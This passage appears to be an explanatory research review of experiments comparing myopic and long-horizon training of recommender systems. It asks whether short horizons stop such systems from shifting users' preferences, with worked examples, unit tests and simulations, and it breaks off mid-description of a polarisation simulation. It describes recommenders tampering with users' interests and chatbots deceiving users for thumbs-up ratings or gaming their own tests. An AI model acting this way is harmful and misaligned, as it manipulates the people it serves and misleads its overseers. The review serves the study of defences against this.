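# Do Short-Sighted AI Policies Manipulate People Less? Experiments Comparing Myopic and Long-Horizon Training

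## What is being compared, and what would count as manipulation

Many AI systems learn from their users' reactions. A recommender system, which picks articles, videos or products for someone, learns from clicks and watch time, and a chatbot may learn from thumbs-up ratings. Such a system can raise its score by serving people better, but also by changing them or corrupting their judgement of it. Myopic training is one proposed defence. It credits each action only with the immediate reward, so an action earns nothing for its later effects on the person. Researchers have tested this idea by training short-sighted and far-sighted versions of the same system and comparing their effects on users, who are nearly always simulated.

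### Policies, rewards and horizons

The experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action may change the next state. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes media recommendation this way. The state records how the user reacted to recent recommendations, the action is recommending the next article or bundle of articles, and the reward is a measure of engagement, such as a click.

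Training normally aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards from now on and gives later ones less weight:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, a click ten steps away is worth about a third of a click now. At γ = 0, every term after the first vanishes, so the best policy, called the myopic policy, picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward. The optimization horizon is the number of steps whose rewards influence how training reinforces an action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, note that setting γ to 0 is equivalent to a horizon of one step. A designer can shorten the horizon by cutting the sum off after a fixed number of terms, or more gradually by lowering γ. In what follows, a long-horizon policy is one whose training also credits an action with later rewards.

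A myopic policy can still take actions that pay off in the long run if an overseer rewards them immediately for looking useful later (non-myopic approval). Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting γ to 0 in the code does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

Changing users can raise a recommender's score. Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve, or because the users become easier to predict. The latter can happen when hard-to-predict users leave, or when the remaining users' interests shift. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that reinforcement learning "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

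The program doesn't need a theory of its users to do any of this. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics. The records leave out the interests that drive the clicks, but recommendations can still change those interests. The recommender only has to learn, by trial and error, that certain early recommendations are followed by more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the resulting strategy user tampering.

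### A two-step example

Suppose a recommender shows a user two articles, one after the other, and earns 1 for each click. A neutral user clicks a balanced article with probability 0.6 and a sensational one with probability 0.5. Seeing a sensational article makes the user keen, whether or not they click it, and a keen user clicks sensational articles with probability 0.9. (Assume that keen users still click balanced articles with probability 0.6, and that they stay keen.)

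The myopic policy compares 0.6 with 0.5 and shows the balanced article. The user stays neutral, the same comparison comes up again, and the expected total is 1.2 clicks. The two-step policy can do better by showing the sensational article twice, for 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. It gives up a tenth of a click now to gain three tenths later. With discounting, the sensational pair wins when

$$0.5 + 0.9\gamma > 0.6 + 0.6\gamma,$$

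which holds whenever γ exceeds 1/3. If the interaction went on forever instead of stopping after two articles, the threshold would fall to 1/4, since a keen user would go on paying back the initial loss.

This is the pattern predicted by the case for myopic training, that a longer horizon leads to more influence on the user. It is also a small example of what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high return only because at least two steps work together. Showing the sensational article to a neutral user loses clicks on its own and increases the total return only because of the steps that follow.

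If the neutral user's click rate on sensational articles is raised from 0.5 to 0.65, the myopic policy shows the sensational article because 0.65 is higher than the other article's 0.6. This makes the user keen, even though the policy gets no credit for the keenness. Both policies now behave identically, so an experimenter who compared them would report that horizon made no difference, although both had changed every user.

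Other numbers give other answers. The table shows four versions of the example, with expected clicks over the two steps in brackets.

| Neutral user's click rate on a sensational article | User's click rate on sensational articles after seeing one | Myopic policy shows | Two-step policy shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | balanced, balanced (1.2) | sensational, sensational (1.4) |
| 0.65 | 0.9 | sensational, sensational (1.55) | sensational, sensational (1.55) |
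| 0.5 | 0.65 | balanced, balanced (1.2) | balanced, balanced (1.2) |
| 0.65 | 0.3 (and 0.3 on balanced ones) | sensational, either (0.95) | balanced, sensational (1.25) |

When keenness raises the click rate only to 0.65, influencing the user loses more clicks than it gains over two steps, so neither policy does it. Over four steps with no discounting, influence would yield more clicks (2.45 against 2.4). A long-horizon policy that leaves users alone may therefore do so only because its horizon was too short. The bottom row of the table models clickbait, where a sensational article draws a click but leaves the user disillusioned with everything on the site. The myopic policy shows this article straight away and does the damage then, while the two-step policy shows it only at the end, when there are no later clicks to lose.

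Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, identify three effects of a longer horizon. It can make new kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps to carry out. It can make influence worthwhile when the benefits would arrive too late for a short horizon to include them. It can also take in the long-term harms of influence, which reduces the incentive to influence people. In one of their toy cases, a user named Bob scores his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100 and, once converted, scores each further exposure at +100. Converting Bob is worthwhile only from the third step on. They also prove a result for a simple class of users who have two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible switch between them. If the converted user yields a higher average reward than the unconverted one could, a long enough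 horizon always favours influence. Their clickbait case shows the opposite pattern, in which a short horizon favours influence and a longer one discourages it. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Control incentives and side effects

In the original version of the example, the two-step policy makes the user keen because keenness raises its return. In the 0.65 version, the myopic policy makes the user keen just as surely, but keenness does not affect its objective. Describing the experiments requires separate terms for these two cases.

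An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can raise its training objective by influencing that variable. Carey and colleagues make this precise by asking whether the agent's expected utility would change if the variable alone took the value it would have had under a different decision. They also give a test that needs only a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A control incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to something that counts toward the objective. *Agent Incentives* (2021) applies the same criterion to a content recommender and finds such an incentive over the user's opinions.

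In the two-article example, the first article affects keenness, which affects the second click. The two-step objective counts the second click, so this causal chain ends in something the agent is rewarded for. Setting γ to 0 removes the second click from the objective, so the chain no longer leads to any reward the agent is trained to pursue. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a myopic agent has a control incentive over the present state and reward but nothing later, while an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over all future states and rewards.

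A side effect is a change in the user that the policy causes but that its objective does not reward. Myopic training removes the incentive to control the user's later states, but it does not prevent side effects. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, therefore argue that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the state in question is "stable", meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right spots but survives any amount of fumbling. People's political beliefs may be stable in this sense, but the preferences of the users in their news simulation were not. Even a recommender that picked articles at random shifted those preferences, because the users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

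Krueger and colleagues think it is often worse to go further and reward the system for keeping people as they are, since people also change their preferences in response to good arguments and evidence.

Myopia is always relative to the length of a step. Carey and colleagues draw their diagram for a system that counts clicks over a window of time, during which the user's opinions can change. If a designer treats the whole window as a single step, the chain from content to opinion to clicks lies inside that step, and setting γ = 0 does not break it. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a lurid headline agitates the reader just before the click. This dependence on step length is one reason researchers can disagree about whether one-step systems have incentives to influence people.

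*Discovering Agents* (2022) re-examines a recommender example from this literature and finds that, under one plausible reading, the recommender adapts its behaviour to changes in how its content influences the user. The paper therefore questions how reliable the graphical analysis is. Experimenters can use a proof that a control incentive is absent to predict behaviour, but they still need to measure it.

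### What the experiments measure

Manipulation has no agreed definition. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find four elements in existing accounts: an incentive to influence the person, intent (roughly, that the system reliably acts on the incentive through something like planning), covertness, and harm. Each is hard to define precisely. For example, a system that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn has an incentive to change what they believe, and would be useless without one. The experiments covered here mostly vary the incentive and then measure some resulting change or harm. They seldom measure covertness directly. They use three different measures, which can give conflicting results.

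Induced preference shift is the change in a user's preferences that the policy causes, so measuring it requires a baseline. Krueger and colleagues use the user's starting point. They represent interests as a list of numbers and measure the angle-based (cosine) distance between the initial list and the current one. This is easy to compute, but it attributes every change to the policy, including changes that would have happened anyway. Real people's preferences do drift. The dataset released with *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether language models keep up with changing users, follows 160 people whose preferences changed around planned life events over just 13 weeks.

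The alternative is to compare with what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how preferences would evolve under a policy that does nothing. For a recommender, it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use a recommender that picks items at random as the baseline, and call the resulting drift "natural preference shifts". They then take the items a user chose under the trained policy and estimate how much engagement those items would have received under the baseline preferences. A large drop suggests a shift worth investigating.

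The choice of baseline can reverse which policy looks more manipulative. In the original two-article example, the two-step policy makes every user keen and the myopic policy makes none keen, so measured from the start, only the two-step policy shifts anyone. But a recommender that picks at random shows at least one sensational article to three quarters of users, which makes them keen. Against that baseline, the share of keen users differs by 25 percentage points under the two-step policy and by 75 under the myopic policy. Few people would conclude that the myopic policy was more manipulative. A random baseline can mislead because a random recommender also influences users, and in a simulation with sticky preferences its influence can be strong.

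Feedback gaming is obtaining positive feedback by means the designer would reject, such as deceiving the person who gives it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies it in chatbots, and calls users "gameable" if harmful means can influence them to give positive feedback. The researchers measure how often the chatbot behaves harmfully, using either the state of the simulated environment or another language model's judgment. Gaming need not change the user's preferences, since a user may give a thumbs-up simply because the chatbot said a failed flight booking went through. It also doesn't need a long horizon, because the lie and the reward can occur in the same turn.

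The gap between observed reward and true quality is the cleanest of the three when it is available. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model writes tests for a piece of code and then writes code that has to pass them. The observed reward comes partly from the model's own tests, while the true quality comes from a separate set of good tests that the model never trains on. If the observed reward climbs while the held-out score stays low, the model has gamed its evaluation. This works because people can specify what correct code is. There is no such standard for what a person ought to like, so Farquhar and colleagues don't give a "true" score in their news simulation.

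### What makes a comparison fair

An experimenter can attribute a difference between two training runs to horizon only if the runs otherwise match, with the same reward, environment (including every parameter of the simulated users), optimizer and training budget. In the coding experiment and its companions, Farquhar and colleagues give both arms the same supervision and vary only whether rewards from the end of an episode flow back to earlier steps. If they had given extra step-by-step feedback to the myopic arm alone, any improvement might have come from the feedback. Carroll and colleagues likewise train their myopic and long-horizon recommenders with the same algorithm on the same population of simulated users. Krueger and colleagues match random seeds in their recommender simulation, but they vary an outer loop, a slower selection process that runs on top of ordinary training, so their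 result is less direct evidence about horizon.

Even with matched settings, the same learning rate may produce much bigger updates in the long-horizon arm, because a return at γ = 0.9 can be up to ten times as large as a single reward. A long-horizon learner may also have an incentive to manipulate and fail to act on it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present in the environment, one that a given learner would pick up with enough capacity and training, and one that it actually pursues. A null result from a weak or undertrained learner is little evidence that the first two are absent. Farquhar and colleagues also note that in the news simulation, an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which by itself makes their preferences drift faster. Experiments should therefore report accuracy alongside preference shift, since a recommender may cause less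 shift only because it is less accurate.

Comparing training reward does not show which arm did better. A myopic policy will almost always collect less total reward than a long-horizon one (1.2 clicks against 1.4 in the example), and the question is whether the long-horizon policy got the extra reward by manipulating people.

Finally, even if an experiment meets all these conditions, its result may be due to the numbers the designers picked for their users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate. That is reasonable for testing whether a defence works, since the test needs a learner that would otherwise manipulate. But this choice puts the experiment in the top line of the table by design, so the gap it finds between the two policies is not an estimate of the gap on a real platform.

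## Tests of whether a learner set to be myopic really is

A designer who sets γ to 0 expects a policy that never gives up reward now to gain more later. Farquhar and colleagues proved that such an agent has no control incentive over later states, but the proof is about the objective the designer writes down, and the training procedure may still select for something else. To find out when it does, Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments they call unit tests, after the short checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

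An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For a recommender scored on predicting clicks, setting γ to 0 is supposed to hide the incentive to drive away hard-to-predict users. If something else in the training reveals that incentive, the recommender may still not pursue it, since working out which articles drive people away could be too hard. The unit tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it, so its behaviour shows which incentives its training has hidden.

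### A prediction task and a game against one's past self

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers at every step without any information about them. Both are random draws centred on zero and the penalty is the squared error, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance at the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now and reduces the next step's expected penalty by the first number's variance. A learner fails to the extent that it guesses above 0.5 for the second number.

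The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But having cooperated at the previous step adds 1 to the reward, whatever the agent does now. Cooperating therefore lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, which gives a higher discounted return for any γ above 1/2. Over a long run, constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −1/2.

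An agent with γ = 0 should defect every time. Nothing in the present reward favours cooperation, so cooperating is a sign of far-sighted behaviour. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it has the same structure as showing a neutral user a sensational article, which loses clicks now and gains them later. The agent's policy is a single adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting, and the agent does not observe its own last action. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. As baselines, Krueger and colleagues also ran versions in which cooperating leaves the present reward unchanged or raises it, which helps distinguish a systematic tendency to cooperate from noise.

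### How an outer loop undoes γ = 0

Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning settings such as the learning rate during training. It trains many learners in parallel and ranks them by performance after each interval of T steps. It then overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes every learner's settings. In the game, the ranking used only the reward on the last step of each interval. The learners still had γ = 0, and the rewards were unchanged.

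With this addition, many learners failed. Failures were more common with large populations (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and short intervals. In a large population, a few learners are likely to be unusually cooperative by chance, and the outer loop copies them. When the intervals are short, it can copy them more often.

One reason is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale than the learners inside it. If the interval is ten steps, a learner that cooperated throughout earns 0 on the tenth step, and one that defected throughout earns −1/2. Each small training update pushes a learner toward defection, but cooperators rank higher.

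That can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared at T = 1, when the outer loop ranks learners after every single step. Krueger and colleagues propose that selection also exploits a correlation. A learner's policy changes little from one step to the next, so a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, and its present reward is higher for that reason. They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0, under an outer loop that overwrites one agent per step:

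1. One agent switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, thanks to its own earlier cooperation, and the outer loop copies it over a second agent.
2. The original defector now earns −1/2. The new one earns 1/2, because the copy took over an environment in which the last action was cooperative. The outer loop copies the new defector over the old one, which changes nothing.

After a few more steps under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop replaces the defectors one at a time until all five agents cooperate again. Defecting raises an agent's reward once, but then puts that agent at the bottom of the ranking.

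Two control experiments help separate the explanations. In one, the researchers isolated the longer time scale by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that adjusts the learners' parameters to raise their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, which also shows that the problem isn't limited to population-based training.

To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, a method that estimates what each action is worth. With γ = 0, the estimate here is the average reward the action has earned so far. At each step, the agent had a 10% chance of picking an action at random and otherwise took the one with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

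The table of rewards shows how this can happen. If the agent's present action were independent of its last one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But the agent tends to repeat its last action. During a run of defections, nearly every reward is −1/2, which lowers the average for defecting. Once that average falls below the one for cooperating, the agent switches to cooperating, and nearly every reward is 0. Occasional random defections each earn 1/2 and raise the average for defecting until the agent switches back. The next few defections then lower that average again.

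In the failing runs, the average rewards for cooperating and defecting were both around −0.07, which fits the agent's behaviour. Cooperating earns −1 only after a defection, so an average of −0.07 means that 7% of cooperative moves followed one. The same average for defecting means that 43% of defections followed a cooperative move. Since the agent must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, it must cooperate about 86% of the time.

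This calculation never credits an action with a later reward. The agent credits its present cooperation with a benefit that its past cooperation produced. If it could observe its last action, it would keep separate averages for the two rows of the table and find that defecting is better in both. Recommenders usually can't observe their users' interests in this way.

The Q-learning failure depends on an unusual starting set-up, though. Of 30 runs, including the original five, 10 failed. All 10 began with one artificial memory of defecting and earning −1/2, and in a state that recorded the agent as having just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. Some failures lasted for 50,000 steps, far beyond the original 3,000, but Krueger and colleagues have no proof that they are permanent. The experiment doesn't show how often a large system would fail in the same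 way.

The game is simple enough to try on quite different systems. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using it to test language models.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, which raises a competitor's score instead of its own, so the outer loop no longer favors cooperation. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next ranking. The method assumes that the copies do not affect one another.

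In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also worked against the outer loop that maximized total reward, and every Q-learning run that used it passed.

Context swapping did not work in the news-recommendation simulation from the same paper. Unlike copies of the game, copies of a user population drift apart, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. Moving learners between populations mostly made learning harder. A real platform would face the same difficulty, and the further problem that its users talk to each other.

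### Which horizons favour influence

Suppose training does deliver a policy that is optimal for the chosen horizon. Whether that policy influences people then depends on the environment, and Carroll and colleagues give a formal account of how. In their model a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ. A recommender trained on clicks over H steps approximately maximizes

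$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where s is the rest of the state, a is the action, and the person's cognitive state at each step determines the reward for that step. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximizes it gives θ a different course, in probability, from the one it would take under a policy that does nothing.

An incentive to influence is broader than a control incentive because it includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for behaving randomly. If random behaviour happens to change people, the objective counts as creating an incentive to influence them, although the system gains nothing from the change. In the two-article example with a click rate of 0.65, the myopic policy has no control incentive over the user's keenness, but it does have an incentive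 to influence if doing nothing means showing balanced articles. Some of the disagreement over whether myopia removes such incentives is about which definition to use.

Their theorem about users with an irreversible switch between two sets of preferences also requires finitely many states, actions with predictable outcomes, and a switch that the system can reach. Over a long enough horizon, flipping the switch then earns more total reward whenever it raises the long-run average, because getting to the switch loses a fixed amount of reward, however large, while the gain afterwards grows in proportion to the number of steps.

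The condition about the long run matters. In another of their examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them costs 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. The totals are:

| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system influences | Total if it leaves the person alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | leave alone |
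| 5 | 4 | 5 | leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | leave alone |

With a one-step horizon, the system cannot influence the person, because the change takes two steps. With a horizon of two to five steps it can, but it would get less reward by doing so. Influence is optimal only at horizons of six to 15 steps. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, though they don't expect anything so contrived in practice.

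An experiment that compares γ = 0 with one long horizon therefore samples only two points on a curve that may rise and fall. In the example above, researchers who compared horizons of one and 20 steps would find no influence at either and miss the influence at horizons in between. A system can also have several ways to influence people, each with its own thresholds. A longer horizon might make clickbait unrewarding while making it worthwhile to encourage addiction.

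"Horizon" also has two meanings here. It can be the length of an episode, after which nothing counts, or how far ahead a system looks each time it chooses. In the clickbait version of the two-article example, the two-step policy shows the sensational article last. On a platform where the user keeps coming back, a system that always looks two steps ahead never reaches the last step, so it would show a balanced article every time.

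### When the stated horizon is not the effective one

γ = 0 limits how far ahead an objective reaches only if the reward itself is short-term. Many recommenders choose one item at a time, taking whichever has the highest predicted score, and look myopic for that reason. But the score may be a forecast of something that takes a while to happen. Carroll and colleagues point to YouTube's recommender as of 2016, which picked videos by how long it expected the user to go on watching in that session. That depends on what the user does afterwards, and also on what the recommender shows next.

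They argue that if the owners of such a system repeatedly retrain it on its own results, it approaches the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. In each round, the owners deploy a policy that always takes the item with the highest predicted long-term score, then retrain the predictor on the results so that it estimates the scores that items receive under this new policy. Policy iteration, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning, alternates between the same two steps. It estimates the long-run value of each action under the current policy, switches to the action with the highest value, and repeats until it reaches the optimal long-horizon policy.

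Suppose the recommender in the original two-article example predicts clicks over the whole session and starts by showing balanced articles, apart from a few random experiments. In its first round of data, opening with a balanced article yields an average of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 clicks. Opening with a sensational one yields about 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, since a balanced article usually follows, so the recommender keeps opening with balanced articles. But its experiments have produced a few keen users, who click sensational articles with probability 0.9, and it starts showing them a second sensational article. In the next round of data, opening with a sensational article yields 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The recommender now makes every user keen, as the two-step policy did, even though outside its experiments it has only chosen the article with the highest predicted score.

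The argument assumes that the predictions become accurate enough, even for items the present policy rarely shows, that users respond the same way from one round to the next, and that the recommender always chooses the top-scoring item. Actual platforms filter and reorder their lists, for instance to add variety. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates are hard to obtain and that real conditions keep changing, and they leave open how much this weakens the effect. As a rule of thumb, they take such a system's effective horizon to be the longest among the metrics it optimizes. Testing whether a recommender is myopic therefore requires checking what it predicts and how often its owners retrain it, as well as γ.

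The unit of time can cause the same confusion with chatbots. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training is myopic if a step is one reply, since each reply is credited only for its own rating. But if a step is one token (a word or piece of a word), it is far-sighted, because the early tokens of a reply are credited for a rating that comes at the end.

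A nominally far-sighted system can also turn out to be short-sighted. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pantea (2022) trained recommenders at γ = 0.5 on simulated users with changing interests. Each user began a session with a fixed budget of time, and high-quality items restored a little of it, so a far-sighted recommender would favour quality even when other items were of more immediate interest to the user. But the average quality of what the trained recommenders chose stayed at around 0.67, compared with 0.64 to 0.66 for a recommender that chose at random, and Pantea concluded that they were behaving myopically.

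This is plausible because at γ = 0.5 a reward ten steps away has about a thousandth of its original weight. Users had 500 units of time and items took about five units each, so a session ran to about a hundred items, and the extra time gained from quality came at the very end. For this purpose, γ = 0.5 was practically the same as 0, and even γ = 0.9 would have been too low.

However, the experiment is weak evidence. Pantea ran no comparison at γ = 0 or at a higher value, used only three random seeds, and inferred myopia from the flat quality scores. One of the two main algorithms collected barely more reward than random choice, so it may have learned very little. The better one collected 9 to 14% more than random choice, but quality had only a small effect on the time budget, so a far-sighted learner could have missed it too. Only further runs at other discount factors, which Pantea recommends,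 could show whether the horizon caused the flat scores.

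## Recommender simulations with hand-written users

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues also built a small news site with simulated readers to see whether the same failure would lead a recommender to change people. Other researchers have since rerun it or written their own simulations. In all of these simulations, the designers write the rules for how recommendations change the users. Few of the studies simply compare a low discount factor with a high one, and some have no myopic arm.

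### The 2020 news simulation

The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty score, which determines how often its members visit, and a list of ten numbers for its interest in each type of article. One step goes like this:

1. A user arrives. Types with higher loyalty are more likely to turn up.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, sees the user's type and picks an article for the top position.
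3. The user clicks an article, most likely one of a type that interests them.
4. The loyalty of that user type changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. The type's interest in the topic of the top article rises by a small fixed amount, whatever the user clicked. The simulation then rescales the list to a fixed length, so interest in every other topic falls slightly.

Step 4 represents people gradually leaving a site that doesn't suit them. Step 5 represents the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. Together, these steps let a recommender become more accurate in both of the improper ways described earlier, by losing users who are hard to predict and by shifting the interests of the rest.

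Krueger and colleagues compared two myopic training setups rather than two discount factors. In both arms, the network learns to predict the current click and gets no credit for later ones. Each trial has 20 recommenders working on 20 copies of the site, which start with identical users. One arm uses only this learning. The other adds an outer loop, population-based training, which overwrites the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps. Here it does nothing else, not even adjust the learning rate, so it can affect users only through which recommenders survive. The researchers ran 20 trials of each arm with matching random seeds.

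They measured two kinds of shift. For interests they used the cosine distance from the initial list, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A type that starts out equally interested in two topics and ends up interested in only one has moved by 45 degrees, a distance of about 0.29. For the make-up of the audience they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

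$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here p is the current share of each user type and q is the initial share. The divergence is zero if the shares haven't changed. If there were ten equally common types at the start and only one of them remains, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and ended higher. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The audience typically collapsed to a single user type within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues stress that this simulation produces some shift by construction, so the finding is that the outer loop added to it.

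Greater accuracy could explain some of that increase, so the researchers also plotted shift against accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more of both kinds of shift than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60%, they caused less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

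This is a reasonable reading, but matching on accuracy isn't a clean control. Accuracy is partly a result of the shift, because users with narrow interests are easier to predict. Two recommenders with 65% accuracy may have reached it in different ways and at different points in training.

Context swapping failed here. When the researchers combined it with the outer loop, it did not significantly change the speed or size of the shift.

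### Removing the incentive but not the drift

Farquhar and colleagues used the same news site to test another remedy, the path-specific objective from their 2022 paper. This objective leaves out any effect an action has on reward through parts of the world that the designers have marked as "delicate". A part is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. To score an action, the designers estimate the reward it would have earned if the delicate parts had developed as they would under some default action.

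They illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. For the path-specific agent, the designers mark the person's position as delicate and score every plan as though the person stayed put. Under this scoring the short route is always blocked, so pushing the person gains nothing and the agent takes the long route.

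However, if one action in ten is random, the agent sometimes barges by accident. It then takes the short way, because it still responds to where the person actually is. Its average reward is 1.43, above the 1 it could earn without barging. So the objective removes the reason to barge, but it doesn't prevent barging or stop the agent from benefiting when it happens.

On the news site, Farquhar and colleagues marked users' interests as delicate. They left loyalty out, on the grounds that a site may fairly win loyalty by serving people well. The network went on learning from real clicks. What they changed was the score by which the outer loop ranked recommenders, which now asked how each one would have done if users' interests had followed a course it had not influenced. They tried three such courses:

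- interests stay as they were at the start;
- interests develop as they would under a recommender that picks at random;
- each user type's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

Under the first of these, a recommender that has turned its readers into sports fans gets no credit for sports articles they would have ignored before.

Over 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the one based on a random recommender doing marginally better. Accuracy was about the same as without the intervention, and the make-up of the audience shifted as much as before, as the researchers intended. The intervention added less than 15% to training time.

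This comparison is better evidence about incentives than the plot of shift against accuracy, because both arms use the same network and outer loop and have similar accuracy. They differ only in whether the ranking rewards a recommender for having altered people's interests, so the reduction in drift is a fair estimate of how much the incentive contributed.

Interests still drifted, as they do in this simulation even under random recommendations. A recommender with no incentive to change anyone still learns what each type likes best and shows more of it, which strengthens that preference and makes the same choice more likely next time. In this rerun, context swapping initially slowed learning and so reduced drift, which made it look better than it was. It later improved accuracy, and the drift ended up larger.

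On a real platform, the designers would also have to estimate how someone's interests would have developed under other recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects that extend beyond one step, so estimating them takes a simulator or further assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with scoring recommendations against a frozen model of a user's tastes. If someone became interested in politics of their own accord, a recommender scored this way would keep showing them very little of it.

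### Tampering with simulated voters

Neither version of the news simulation contains a learner that plans ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained one. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a single user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns 1 for each click. Each episode draws one of five users, who start with these click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
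|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the simulation, partisan users become more partisan when they see an article from the opposing side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the result at 0.75. The rule works the same way for right-wing users, and centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they say their version is greatly simplified.

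The incentive is easy to work out for the strong-left user. Showing a right-wing article first instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 of a click. If it raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles by a fraction f, it gains 0.4f on each of the 29 recommendations that follow, or 11.6f in total. The provocation pays whenever f is more than about 2.6%. (This ignores discounting, which hardly matters here because γ was 0.999.)

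The learner used Q-learning with a table of values, a method that provably converges to the optimal policy. The researchers chose it over the neural-network version common in industry because a neural network might fail to find the tampering strategy, which would hide the incentive to tamper. The recommender observed only how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked, not the user's opinions.

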